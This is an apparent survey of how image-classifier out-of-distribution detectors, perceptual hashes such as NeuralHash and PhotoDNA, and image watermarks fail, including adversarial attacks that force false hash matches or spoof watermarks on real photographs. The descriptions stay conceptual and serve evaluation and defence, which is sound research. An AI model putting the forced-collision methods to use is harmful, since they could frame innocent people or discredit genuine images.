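Contamination, where out-of-distribution test photographs contain objects from trained classes, lowers the scores of good detectors. One such photograph shows a flying fox (a bat) with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges, which are a trained class, and accepted the image, so the test counted a false positive. A ResNet-50 labelled the image "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and rejected it, which the test counted as correct.

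Contamination has a large effect on the scores. If 59.5% of the images in a test set show classes the model was trained on, a perfect detector that accepts 95% of those images will have a measured false-positive rate of about 57%, even though it rejects every image that is truly out of distribution. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Species, the rate for a vision transformer fell by 25.6 percentage points with softmax confidence and by 33.2 points with a stronger detector, so contamination had made the difference between the two detectors look smaller.

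Their replacement, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 5,879 photographs in 64 classes. The three researchers inspected every image themselves and discarded any that showed even part of an object from a training class, along with all doubtful cases. They applied the class definitions strictly, so they would not count a Sumatran orangutan as out-of-distribution, because ImageNet lists "orangutan" as a synonym for one of its classes. They chose the classes to be varied and difficult, so the average over NINCO does not estimate how often a detector fails on photographs in general.

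Other researchers have since used similar sets. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes NINCO, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD. ImageNet-OOD contains 31,807 hand-curated photographs from 637 classes.

### Detectors that pass one test and fail the other

Alongside NINCO, Bitterwolf's team also provided 17 "unit tests", each with 400 simple synthetic images that any good detector should reject, such as plain black, plain white or noise. These tests have a practical use because a camera that fails or has a covered lens can produce a blank image. A detector fails a unit test if it accepts more than 10% of the images.

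The team kept the unit tests out of the average because a false-positive rate of 20% on single-colour images would be serious but would hardly show in an average over 64 classes of photographs. They suggested reporting the number of failed tests separately.

Many of the detectors they tested use the network's features, the list of numbers in the layer just before the class scores. The Mahalanobis detector stores the average features $\mu_c$ of each class and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how features vary within classes. It scores an image with features $h$ by its distance from the nearest class average:

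$$S(x) = -\min_c\, (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

The matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar photographs vary little. ViM (virtual-logit matching) measures how much of $h$ lies outside the main directions of the training features and compares this with the class scores. The cosine detector compares the direction of $h$ with that of each class average and ignores the length of $h$.

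The table gives false-positive rates for two classifiers that had first trained on the larger ImageNet. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network.

| Classifier | Detector | NINCO average | Black | White | Grey | Rademacher noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | Softmax confidence | 51.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Vision transformer | Mahalanobis | 27.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
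| Vision transformer | ViM | 32.6% | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0% |
| Vision transformer | Cosine | 46.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt | Softmax confidence | 47.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt | Mahalanobis | 49.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 42.5% |
| ConvNeXt | ViM | 41.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 41.2% |
| ConvNeXt | Cosine | 44.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On ConvNeXt, ViM was the best of these four detectors on the NINCO photographs, but it accepted every blank image. Softmax confidence rejected all the blank images but accepted nearly half of the photographs. Someone who tested only on blank images and noise would choose softmax confidence over ViM, and testing only on NINCO would reverse that choice.

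The same conflict appeared across the wider study. Relative Mahalanobis gave some of the most consistent results on NINCO. But Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis and ViM each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of 26 classifiers, while the cosine detector failed several on only seven. The study does not explain why, but one possible reason is that a blank image produces unusually weak features, which affects a distance but not a direction.

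The two tests sometimes agree. The Mahalanobis detector on the vision transformer had the lowest average on NINCO of any combination in the study, and it also rejected every blank and noisy image in the table.

Even that detector, which averaged 27.5%, varied widely between classes. It accepted none of the photographs in several classes, but 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often classified as sea lions. It also accepted 84% of the doughnuts, often classified as bagels. A person might excuse confusing the seals with sea lions, but probably not the doughnuts with bagels. A related transformer with a "fur seal" class identified 92% of the same seals correctly, so the photographs contain enough information to tell the two animals apart.

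### Attacked noise and attacked photographs

All these results are for images that nobody altered to fool the detector. OpenMax was an early example of how much an attack can change them. It rejected Rozsa's squares of noise until a slight change made it classify them as "goldfish". Bendale and Boult's original test of OpenMax with natural images had a separate weakness. It used 360 supposedly unknown classes, but Bitterwolf's team found that 26.9% of a sample from them contained classes the network was trained on.

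Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, extended Sehwag's earlier attacks on detectors to six methods. The attacker wants the detector to accept an outside image and the classifier to give it a chosen label $T$. If $D(x)$ measures how unfamiliar the detector finds the image, the search minimises

$$\lambda\, D(x) + \ell\big(f(x), T\big)$$

within a limit of 8 steps out of 255 per pixel value. The first term gets the image past the detector and the second moves it towards the label. The team tried different values of $\lambda$ and kept the best results.

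The table shows false-positive rates for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Network agnostophobia is a training method similar to Outlier Exposure. The autoencoder detector uses the same kind of network as MagNet and rejects images that it reconstructs poorly. Deep SVDD fits a sphere around the features of familiar images and rejects images whose features fall outside it.

| Detector | ImageNet photographs, unaltered | ImageNet photographs, attacked | Gaussian noise, unaltered | Gaussian noise, attacked |
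|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 24.7% | 100% | 13.3% | 99.6% |
| Network agnostophobia | 22.2% | 97.1% | 0% | 45.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 7.3% | 88.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Autoencoder | 53.5% | 82.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Deep SVDD | 58.6% | 99.5% | 18.4% | 99.0% |
| Outlier Exposure | 31.1% | 100% | 0% | 71.2% |

Four of the six detectors rejected all the unaltered noise, but that is weak evidence of how they handle attacks. Two of the four accepted about half or more of the attacked noise, and all four accepted most of the attacked photographs. The Mahalanobis detector would look perfect in a test that used only noise, attacked or not, but it accepted nearly nine in ten attacked photographs.

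Results on noise also varied more with the network than results on photographs did, so a single success on noise is weak evidence about a method in general. When the team replaced the Wide ResNet with a DenseNet, the false-positive rate of Outlier Exposure rose from 0% to 99.5% on unaltered Gaussian noise, but only from 31.1% to 36.6% on ImageNet photographs. The autoencoder's perfect score on attacked noise also conflicts with Sehwag's finding that most attacked noise got past MagNet.

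The Mahalanobis detector's acceptance rate also varied among photographs. It accepted 7.3% of unaltered ImageNet photographs but 76.5% of the ones the team collected online. Blurring or geometrically distorting the ImageNet photographs made it accept about five times as many, even though such damage should make them less like in-distribution images.

Adversarial training of the classifier made attacks harder but often worsened detection on unaltered images. With Outlier Exposure, it raised the false-positive rate from 31.1% to 68.6% on ImageNet photographs and from 0% to 93.7% on Gaussian noise.

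Under attack, the rate on that noise was 67.1%, which is lower than with no attack. The search also had to reach a chosen label, and this sometimes worked against getting past the detector. The attack didn't make the noise easier to detect in any useful sense, because an attacker who only wanted to get past the detector could have submitted the untouched noise. A test should therefore count an image as a success for the attacker if either the original or the altered version gets past the detector.

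### Training for the worst case

Outlier Exposure lowers confidence at the outliers themselves, so an attacker may still find a confident image nearby. ACET, the noise training by Hein's team described earlier, makes this harder by using PGD to find confident images near the noise and training on those too. But PGD gives no guarantee, since a better search might find an image it missed.

GOOD, a 2020 method by Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, trains a network on natural outliers and calculates an upper limit on its confidence for every image within the attacker's budget. The calculation passes ranges of values through the network instead of single values. Suppose a unit computes $2a - 3b$, where $a$ is 0.5, $b$ is 0.2 and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. The unit normally outputs 0.4, but the largest $a$ and the smallest $b$ give its highest possible output, $2(0.6) - 3(0.1) = 0.9$.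 Repeating this through every layer gives a limit on the final confidence, which training then lowers.

The limit holds against any attack within the budget, known or unknown. But it can be much higher than the true maximum, because the calculation may combine extreme values that couldn't occur together in one image. It also applies separately to each image tested, so a low limit around a photograph of a beach doesn't guarantee anything about a distant patch of noise, or the reverse.

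More recent work has tried to protect familiar images as well. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines adversarial training with a search for network weights that can be changed slightly with little effect on the loss. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) uses smoothing instead, which usually means scoring many randomly altered copies of an image and combining the results, so that one carefully chosen change has less influence.

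The 2025 paper also criticises earlier detectors for rejecting perturbed photographs of trained classes as if they were outside images. If a detector rejects 60 of 100 perturbed hummingbird photographs, those rejections are successes in a test for tampering but errors in a test of whether the detector still recognises familiar objects. This ambiguity does not arise with noise, because a detector should reject noise whether or not somebody has altered it.

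## False matches in image-matching and watermark systems

A classifier that labels static "goldfish" usually harms nobody, but a false positive in a system that searches for images of child sexual abuse can lead a company to suspend an innocent person's account or report them to the authorities. Many of these systems check whether a picture matches one on a list of known images, rather than classifying it.

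### Perceptual hashing

A perceptual hash function turns an image into a short code, called a hash. The hash should stay the same, or nearly the same, when someone resizes, compresses or slightly recolours the image. An image-matching system computes a hash for each new image and compares it with a list of hashes, so it can check for a match without copies of the listed images.

Apple's NeuralHash uses a neural network to turn a picture into 128 numbers, then reduces these to a 96-bit code. Microsoft's PhotoDNA uses traditional image processing and produces a 1,152-bit code. Even near-identical pictures usually get slightly different PhotoDNA codes, so the system reports a match when the distance between two codes is below a threshold. According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, hundreds of technology companies and the US National Center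 for Missing and Exploited Children use PhotoDNA.

Every function of this kind has hash collisions, because there are far more possible images than codes. Its reliability depends on how often it gives the same code to two images that people see as different. If NeuralHash's 96 bits behaved like independent coin tosses, someone would have to hash about $2^{48}$ images, or 281 trillion, before finding such a pair.

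### The NeuralHash collisions of 2021

In 2021 Apple proposed using NeuralHash to check photographs uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. Apple engineers said an account would be flagged only after about 30 matches. According to Roboflow (2021), a computer-vision company, news broke on 18 August that researchers had extracted the NeuralHash network from Apple's operating system. Someone using the name Asuhariet Ygvar had converted it to a common format, and Cory Cornelius then made an artificial image with the same NeuralHash code as a photograph of a dog.

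Roboflow used CLIP to rank 10,000 common English words by how well they matched each picture. "Dog" came second for the photograph. The best matches for the artificial image were "generated", "ir", "computed" and "lcd". The collision showed that someone with the network could make an image match the code of a chosen photograph, but the two were easy to tell apart with a second model.

A day later, Roboflow reported that the artificial images had improved significantly. It had also searched 1.43 million ImageNet pictures for accidental collisions. Apart from 8,272 exact duplicates, it found 595 collisions. Nearly all were between copies of the same picture with a different size, crop or watermark, which NeuralHash is meant to match. Two pairs were real errors, in which a nail matched a ski and a hatchet matched a nematode (a kind of worm).

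These pairs showed that false matches can happen without an attacker, so keeping the network secret would not prevent them. They did not show that anyone could alter an innocent picture to produce a particular code. All four pictures had plain backgrounds, so they may be unlike most photographs on people's phones.

Roboflow found two false matches among about 1.02 trillion distinct pairs of ImageNet images, a rate of about one in 500 billion. It gave the rate as 2 in 2 trillion because it counted every pair twice. Apple had reported three false matches from comparing 100 million images with a list of unknown length. The two rates would be equal if that list had about 15,000 codes, but Roboflow's would be about 65 times higher if it had a million. Roboflow considered it plausible that the rates were similar, which is hard to rule out with only two false matches in one test and three in the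 other.

### Photographs altered to match

In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) tested whether they could alter ordinary photographs to produce matching codes. They used 20,580 photographs of dogs as a stand-in for the secret list and altered 10,000 other ImageNet photographs. In 90.81% of cases, the altered photograph got exactly the same code as one of the dog photographs. One of these matches was a photograph of a protest march, which was still recognizable after the alteration.

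The altered photographs had an average visual similarity of 0.96 to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match. Most contained patches of colour, which the team described as sometimes conspicuous but often hardly noticeable. The largest change to any pixel value in each photograph averaged 0.31 on the network's scale of −1 to 1, or about 40 steps out of 255. That is well above the limit of 8 usually used in tests of classifiers, although most values changed far less. The team did not report testing whether people noticed the changes.

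Each photograph only had to match the closest code on the list, so the 90.81% figure is not the success rate for one code chosen in advance. But an attacker who wants to frame someone only needs to match some code on the list, and a longer list would offer more codes to match.

Struppek and colleagues warned that an organisation that controlled the list could also use such images to identify political opponents. It could spread altered protest photographs on social media and see whose devices reported a match.

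### Unaltered photographs of faces

The ImageNet search found very few errors, but most phones contain many photographs of people. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested NeuralHash on 202,599 photographs without people and as many celebrity portraits. They also blurred the portraits in four ways, because people sometimes blur faces in abuse images to hide identities. They compared the colliding pictures by eye and did not count doubtful cases as errors.

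They tested PhotoDNA on the same images at two thresholds, 150 and 175, which earlier research had recommended. Microsoft has not disclosed the threshold it uses. The table shows how many false collisions they found and the share of images they would expect to have false collisions in larger collections.

| Function and images | False collisions | Images involved | Estimate for 1 million images | Estimate for 100 million images |
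|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, no people | 0 | 0 | none given | none given |
| NeuralHash, unblurred portraits | 12 | 24 | 0.06% | 5.46% |
| NeuralHash, light blur | 12 | 25 | 0.06% | 6.18% |
| NeuralHash, only the face blurred | 6 | 12 | 0.03% | 2.52% |
| NeuralHash, medium blur | 126 | 260 | 0.65% | 48.25% |
| NeuralHash, heavy blur | 270 | 588 | 1.48% | 77.51% |
| PhotoDNA, unblurred portraits, threshold 150 | 1 | 2 | 0.005% | 0.51% |
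| PhotoDNA, unblurred portraits, threshold 175 | 32 | 64 | 0.16% | 16.1% |

For unblurred portraits, NeuralHash gave about one false collision for every 1.7 billion pairs, roughly 300 times the rate on ImageNet. It gave none for photographs without people, but this is weak evidence that such photographs are safe from false collisions, because at the ImageNet rate a set of that size would contain only 0.04 on average.

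Faces collide more often because NeuralHash does not use its 96 bits evenly on them. If bit $i$ equals 1 in a share $p_i$ of the codes, and the bits are independent, the chance that two codes are identical is

$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{96}\big(p_i^2 + (1-p_i)^2\big)$$

Two randomly chosen images agree on a bit 50% of the time if that bit equals 1 in half of all images, and 68% of the time if it equals 1 in 80% of them. Every bit equalled 1 in between 35% and 65% of photographs without people. On unblurred portraits, 30 bits fell outside that range, and on heavily blurred ones 61 did.

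Uneven bits explain only part of the problem. By this formula, the first false collision among unblurred portraits should have come after about $2^{43.5}$ images, or 12 trillion, but it came after about 70,000. The bits also depended on one another, so many of them repeated information from other bits.

The functions also missed many real matches. The portraits included at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates, and NeuralHash failed to give identical codes to about two-thirds of them. Apple's documents indicate that its system would also have accepted nearly identical codes, which would catch more copies but produce more false matches. PhotoDNA missed about 24% of the copies at a threshold of 150 and 18% at 175.

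Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel reported their findings to both companies. Apple reproduced all the NeuralHash results. The PhotoDNA results apply to the version in use at the time of publication.

### From collisions to false accusations

The percentages in the table are the share of images that collide with another image in the same collection. A real system compares users' images with a list instead, so the percentages do not give the share of people who would be falsely accused.

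To make the estimates, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked how long an ideal code would have to be to produce as many collisions. For NeuralHash on unblurred portraits, the answer was 30.7 bits. If $n'$ is this equivalent length, the share of $N$ images involved in a collision is about

$$1 - \left(1 - 2^{-n'}\right)^{N-1}$$

The same formula, with $N-1$ replaced by the number of codes on a list, gives the chance that one new portrait falsely matches the list. For a list of one million portraits, the chance is about one in 1,700 with NeuralHash and about one in 20,000 with PhotoDNA at a threshold of 150, although the PhotoDNA estimate rests on a single collision.

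Apple claimed that its system had less than a one in a trillion chance per year of wrongly flagging an account. That rate is much easier to achieve for accounts than for single photographs, because the system flags an account only after about 30 matches. Suppose someone has 10,000 portraits and Apple's list has a million similar ones. At the false-match rate above, about six of the 10,000 would match. If the matches were independent, the chance of at least 30 would be about one in a trillion. With 20,000 portraits, it would be about one in 270,000.

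In practice, matches are not independent. People often keep many pictures of the same face in the same pose, and similar pictures tend to get the same code, so if one picture falsely matches, several others may too. The 30-match threshold is still a strong safeguard, but its strength depends on what photographs people have.

A 2023 European Commission report gave PhotoDNA's false-positive rate as at most one in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced this figure to 2019 testimony by Hany Farid, who helped develop PhotoDNA, and found no explanation of how he had calculated it. They concluded that the real rate is many orders of magnitude higher.

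How far the claimed rate of one in 50 billion is wrong depends on what it counts. At a threshold of 150, the study found one false collision in about 20 billion pairs, which is close to the claimed rate if that rate counts comparisons between two images. If it counts images checked against a whole list, as Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel assume, the claimed rate is far too low for portraits. At a threshold of 175, the study found one false collision for every 640 million pairs, so the claimed rate is too low in either case.

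The researchers had no access to abuse images, and the celebrity portraits they used instead are a poor substitute in some ways. Most show a white person facing the camera against a limited range of backgrounds, and pictures this similar may falsely match unusually often. The results still show that error rates measured on general photographs do not apply to faces.

### Forced matches in PhotoDNA

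PhotoDNA, which doesn't use a neural network, can also be made to produce false matches. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) gave the first mathematical description of a function that produced the same codes as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images. With this description, the researchers could make two different images share a code, or make one image match another's existing code.

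Reported success rates for the attacks were at or close to 100% on a varied set of images, and the results were tested on PhotoDNA itself. The attacks took seconds or minutes on a laptop, while earlier ones had needed hours on parallel machines and produced only near-matches. A long code therefore does not prevent forced matches if an attacker knows how the function works.

### Apple's safeguards and the starting image

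Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* describes three protections Apple had against forged matches besides the 30-match threshold. Apple kept the list of codes secret, checked matches with a second hash function on its own servers, and had people review the images before reporting anyone. The post argues that the first artificial collision therefore changed little.

Keeping the list of codes secret makes forgery harder because an attacker needs a code that is on it, but Educated Guesswork expected some codes to become known. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking what the list contains. Apple planned to require agreement from two countries before adding an image. Roboflow considered this process opaque and open to abuse.

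The second hash function helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Educated Guesswork suggests that the two may have a similar design and proposes that Apple publish figures on how often they agree. The second check also reduces privacy, because Apple must be able to decrypt images to run it. Struppek and colleagues point out that this undermines a main argument for scanning on people's devices.

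Human review is the last protection. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) also recommends it against hash collisions. It works less well if an attacker sends more false matches than the reviewers can handle.

The starting image matters because a forged match harms someone only if they keep the image and upload it, and people are more likely to keep an ordinary photograph than an abstract pattern. Roboflow suggested using a model like CLIP to check whether a matching image was artificially generated. This would probably catch the first collision, but such a model would be much less likely to flag a slightly altered photograph of a protest.

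A reviewer can dismiss an image of static at a glance, but has to look at what a photograph shows. The reviewer should still see that a photograph of a protest march is not abuse, so a plausible photograph does not defeat human review by itself. However, it takes longer to check, and the reviewer may not realise that anyone has tampered with it. A test that used only artificial-looking images would therefore overestimate how well human review protects against false matches, which is one reason to choose base images that an attacker would be likely to use.

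*Media Integrity and Authentication* suggests longer codes as another possible protection, though they need more computing and storage. Longer codes can also reveal more about people's pictures. Struppek's team trained a network to predict an image's ImageNet class from its 96-bit NeuralHash code alone, and it was right 4.34% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance.

### Watermarks on real photographs

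Some AI image generators hide a signal, called a watermark, in their pictures so that a detector can later identify them as AI-generated. The detector produces a false positive when it finds a watermark in a picture that the generator did not make. Someone could deliberately cause a false positive to discredit a genuine photograph, or to make an obscene picture appear to come from a particular company's generator.

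In *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) made real photographs register as watermarked by combining them with a watermarked noise image. They needed access to the watermarking system but not to its internal workings. The attack made every watermarking method they tested worse at separating marked from unmarked images. RivaGAN resisted the attack best, but the detector accepted some forgeries even with a strict threshold. They plotted the results as curves and did not give a success rate for each method.

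This attack starts with a photograph and adds noise only to carry the watermark. Ordinary noise would probably not work because only a small share of possible images contain the right signal. Testing the detector with plain noise, either alone or added to photographs, could therefore miss this weakness.

Saberi and colleagues also proved that a detector cannot always avoid both false positives and missed watermarks. Their theorem applies after someone has added random noise to both marked and unmarked images and then cleaned it off. Let $e_0$ be the share of marked images that the detector misses and $e_1$ the share of unmarked images that it flags. If $W$ measures how far apart the two groups of images were originally, and $s$ is the size of the noise relative to the image, then

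$$e_0 + e_1 \ge 1 - \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{W}{2\sqrt{2}\,s}\right)$$

Here erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. When $W$ equals $s$, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.62, so a detector that misses 10% of marked images must flag at least 52% of unmarked ones. The limit is weak for watermarks that change an image a lot, because $W$ is large for them.

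In practice, this treatment mostly weakened existing watermarks and did not reliably make unmarked images look marked. The theorem shows that no threshold can fix both errors for a faint watermark, and an attacker can also use noise to cause false positives deliberately.

Detectors that look for signs of AI generation rather than a watermark have a similar trade-off. Saberi's team trained several to recognise fake faces, and those that tolerated more random noise were worse at telling real faces from fake ones.

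A later watermark design, *Reject and Report* (2026), is meant to identify forgeries as well as accept or reject marks. One of its checks computes a code for the image and another for a lightly cleaned copy, and reports a forgery if the codes differ too much. In tests, the system accepted no deliberately perturbed forgeries at any perturbation budget tried. The check wrongly flagged 0.4% of clean watermarked images, and at most 2.0% on average after ordinary distortions. The tested forgeries imitated a particular watermarked image, so the results do not show how well the check would work against Saberi's noise attack.

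## Arguments for natural base images and for noise

A photograph keeps its label as long as the change to it is small, so a computer can score thousands of attacked photographs without anyone looking at them. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this label propagation, and add that the rest of image space is hard to evaluate automatically. They report that Goodfellow's team chose small perturbations for this reason, as a toy problem that was easy to score, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 the best defences were trained directly for this test, and they did not seem to work against other kinds of attack.

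Easy labelling does not make the score reliable. According to Gilmer and colleagues, three papers showed that 18 published defences were weaker than first reported. Every label was available, but the original tests used attacks that were too weak.

Noise also has a known correct answer if the classifier may decline to name a class, so a computer can score a million noise images without labels. (People still need to check patterned images, since a few do resemble their class.) The argument from labels is therefore strong when the classifier has to name a class, or when the tester wants to know whether it names objects correctly, which the tester cannot learn from noise.

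### A contest with no perturbation budget

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image, including a rotated photograph or a completely new one. Because no perturbation budget keeps submissions close to photographs whose labels are known, people have to label each submission. If they disagree about what it shows, nobody can say whether the classifier made a mistake or the image is ambiguous. The contest therefore used two classes that people rarely confuse, birds and bicycles, and required the judges to be unanimous.

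The classifier outputs "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". At least three people judge each submission, and the attack succeeds only if all of them are certain that the image shows one class and the classifier outputs the other. They must also be certain that the image doesn't contain the other class, even as a toy or a drawing. The object must be real, complete and unobstructed, and fill at least half of the image, though a photorealistic rendering is allowed.

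Attackers have full access to the classifier, and a single confident mistake breaks it. The classifier may abstain on any attack, but it must correctly label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures, so it can't win by always abstaining. The first classifier to remain unbroken for 90 days wins half of the prize money.

These rules exclude noise images, so a classifier that confidently called every one of them a bird could still win. This is odd, because Brown's team cite Nguyen's fooling images as evidence that high confidence can't be trusted. The form already lets judges answer "definitely no" for both classes, so the organisers could also have counted a confident label on an image that received those answers as a mistake.

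### Valid and invalid test images

Software engineers have a similar disagreement about invalid inputs. A square-root function should return an error when it receives −4, and a careful tester checks that it does. Riccio and Tonella (2022) point out in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that an ordinary image classifier has no such error to return. They define a valid input as one to which a person can confidently assign a label from the classifier's domain. By this definition, static and every correctly chosen photograph in NINCO or ImageNet-O are invalid. The definition suits tests of how a classifier labels images, but not tests of whether it rejects inputs it should reject.

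*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) measured how many invalid images three test generators produce. The generators (DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic) alter pictures of digits until a classifier makes a mistake. Dola's team trained a variational autoencoder, which estimates how probable an image is, on the same digits as the classifier. They counted an image as invalid if the autoencoder gave it a probability below a cut-off, which they chose to best separate real digits from unrelated images, such as pictures of clothing.

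On average, 42% of the generated tests were invalid, including every test from DeepConcolic. When DeepXplore covered part of an MNIST digit, over 90% of the results were invalid, but when it changed the brightness of small random squares, fewer than 1% were.

Invalid images also distorted neuron coverage, a common measure of how thorough a test is. It is the share of a network's neurons whose output passes a set threshold at least once during testing. Invalid tests reached at least as much coverage as valid ones in 72% of Dola's comparisons, which included several variants of the measure. In one example, with a network of 52 neurons, 100 valid tests from DeepXplore covered 36 neurons, 100 invalid ones covered 35, and the two sets together covered 42. Some of that gain may come from running twice as many tests, but the total doesn't show whether a real digit would ever activate the extra six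 neurons.

Dola and colleagues then added the autoencoder's probability to DeepXplore's search, so that it looked for images that were both misclassified and likely. From the same 200 starting images, the new search found 5.6 times as many valid errors on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN. The average time to find a valid error fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. Staying close to real digits is therefore a more efficient way to find errors on digits.

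The 42% figure is less secure because it depends on which model is used to judge the images. The autoencoder rejected fewer than half of DLFuzz's MNIST images on every network, but a second generative model, PixelCNN++, rejected all of them. People accepted far more. Riccio and Tonella showed images from five generators to 220 people, with two people judging each image, and discarded the images on which the two disagreed about validity. Dola's validator rejected about 60% of DLFuzz's MNIST images in this study, but people recognised a digit in every one that was not discarded. DLFuzz had altered the black background that every MNIST digit has, which made the images unlike the model's training images but still easy for people to read.

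An image can be valid and still have the wrong label. The generators started from a picture of a 5, on the assumption that it would stay a 5. The table shows how often people recognised any digit, and how many of the valid images they still saw as a 5.

| Generator | What it alters | Valid, MNIST | Still a 5, MNIST | Valid, SVHN | Still a 5, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Brightness, or patches of pixels | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
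| DLFuzz | Pixels, by adding faint noise | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | The code that a generative model turns into an image | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | The early layers of a generative model | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | The outline of the digit | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

Sinvad's results on SVHN show how this can inflate a count of faults. It generated 100 images that the classifier supposedly misclassified. The two judges agreed on the validity of 74 and saw a digit in 67, but only about six of these still showed a 5. For most of the others, the classifier may have been right not to answer "5". Even DLFuzz's faint noise preserved the label only half the time on SVHN, though house numbers are blurry and people may have misread some of the originals too.

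Starting from a natural image therefore doesn't guarantee a correct label, and a tester who makes more than tiny changes has to check the labels. Some newer generators do much better. People found that only one of 300 ImageNet photographs altered by *DILLEMA* (2025) had lost its label. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) raised the share of MNIST tests that people accepted from 44% (11 of 25) to 80% by keeping the generator closer to typical digits. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) uses a classifier to compare each altered image with its original, so people need to check only the pairs on which the classifier has low confidence. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) counts "unsure" answers separately, since an image that people can't decide about may be a bad test rather than evidence of a fault in the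 network.

### Resemblance to what a system receives

Basart (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, objects that Nguyen's evolved images are "not naturally manifested in the real world". He considers unfamiliar natural images the most urgent problem because classifiers are used in natural settings. He instead looks for unaltered photographs that already fool classifiers. One result is ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs that show trained classes but that a ResNet-50 misclassifies.

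Attackers can use such photographs too. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which someone submits ordinary photographs until the model misclassifies one. They collected examples of people fooling an app that recognises hot dogs, in one case with a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. The attack requires no knowledge of machine learning, and a defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs makes it easier.

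Realism is a much stronger argument for unaltered photographs than for perturbed ones. Basart himself calls an attacker who can change every pixel a largely unrealistic threat. Riccio and Tonella similarly say that altered pixels rarely occur in use unless a camera is faulty, and they consider such tests more relevant to security than to checking ordinary function. A hummingbird photo altered by PGD has a natural base image, but no working camera would produce the altered version.

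Photographs chosen because they fool a classifier are not typical inputs either. For the dragonfly class, Basart's team downloaded 81,413 photographs. Removing those ResNet-50 recognised left 8,925, a second filter left 1,452, and people picked 80 of these, about one in 1,000 of the downloads. The 80 photographs show that a real dragonfly can fool the network, which no test on noise could do. But the network's failure rate on them does not estimate its failure rate in use. A random sample of the system's own inputs would give a better estimate than either noise or known failures.

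### Filtering noise out

Static is also easy to tell from a photograph, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in a photograph but not in static. If a simple filter removes static before it reaches the classifier, the classifier's confidence in static hardly matters.

The filter then becomes part of the system, so it needs testing too. Dola and colleagues suggest this design, with an out-of-distribution detector in front of the classifier. They would test the classifier only on images that the detector accepts, but test the detector on a much wider range of inputs. The detector's tests should include noise to check that the detector rejects invalid inputs, just as tests of a square-root function should include a negative number such as −4.

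Some filters also fail unpredictably. ViM accepted plain white images, for example, and slightly altered noise got past detectors that had rejected plain noise. On ImageNet, both automatic validators that Riccio and Tonella tested accepted every generated image, including some from Sinvad in which people saw no real object, probably because a model trained on such varied photographs learns enough low-level detail to rebuild almost anything. Riccio and Tonella did not test static, so their result is only a reason not to assume that a filter works.

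How well a filter works also depends on whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Gilmer and colleagues point out that if the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples and train a filter on them. An attacker who moves second can design images to evade the filter, as Carlini and Wagner did to break many published detectors. "Easy to filter" is a fair reason to leave noise out of a test only when a particular filter is in place and someone has attacked it.

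### Success on noise as a prediction

There is strong evidence that results on noise are a poor guide to results on photographs. For example, the Mahalanobis detector caught all of Song's attacked noise images but few of the attacked photographs.

But results from photographs don't reliably predict results from noise either. Sehwag's adversarially trained digit network resisted attacks that started from digits, but not those that started from noise or from photographs of other things. So the objection applies to any test with a single kind of base image, and is a reason to add photographs rather than drop noise.

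A detector that accepts plain static has a defect, however well it handles photographs. Noise is therefore a quick first test that can rule a system out, but passing it is not a reason to trust the system.

### What noise offers

Noise does not depend on anyone's photo collection. A tester can describe it in a line ("uniform values from 0 to 1, 224 by 224 pixels, three colours"), and anyone can generate fresh samples. These samples won't accidentally contain an object such as a goldfish, and no developer can have trained on them. By contrast, the choice between fragile and hard photographs changed some of Ozbulak's transfer rates by tens of percentage points. The tester still has to choose a kind of noise, and that choice can also change the score.

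Noise also reaches parts of image space that tests near photographs cannot. Brown and colleagues estimated how many images lie within 16 steps of any ImageNet test photograph. Near a given photograph, each pixel value can take only about an eighth of its 256 levels. Ten values can therefore take only about one in a billion of their possible combinations, and an ImageNet image has over 150,000 values. Even together, the neighbourhoods of all the test photographs make up a vanishingly small part of image space.

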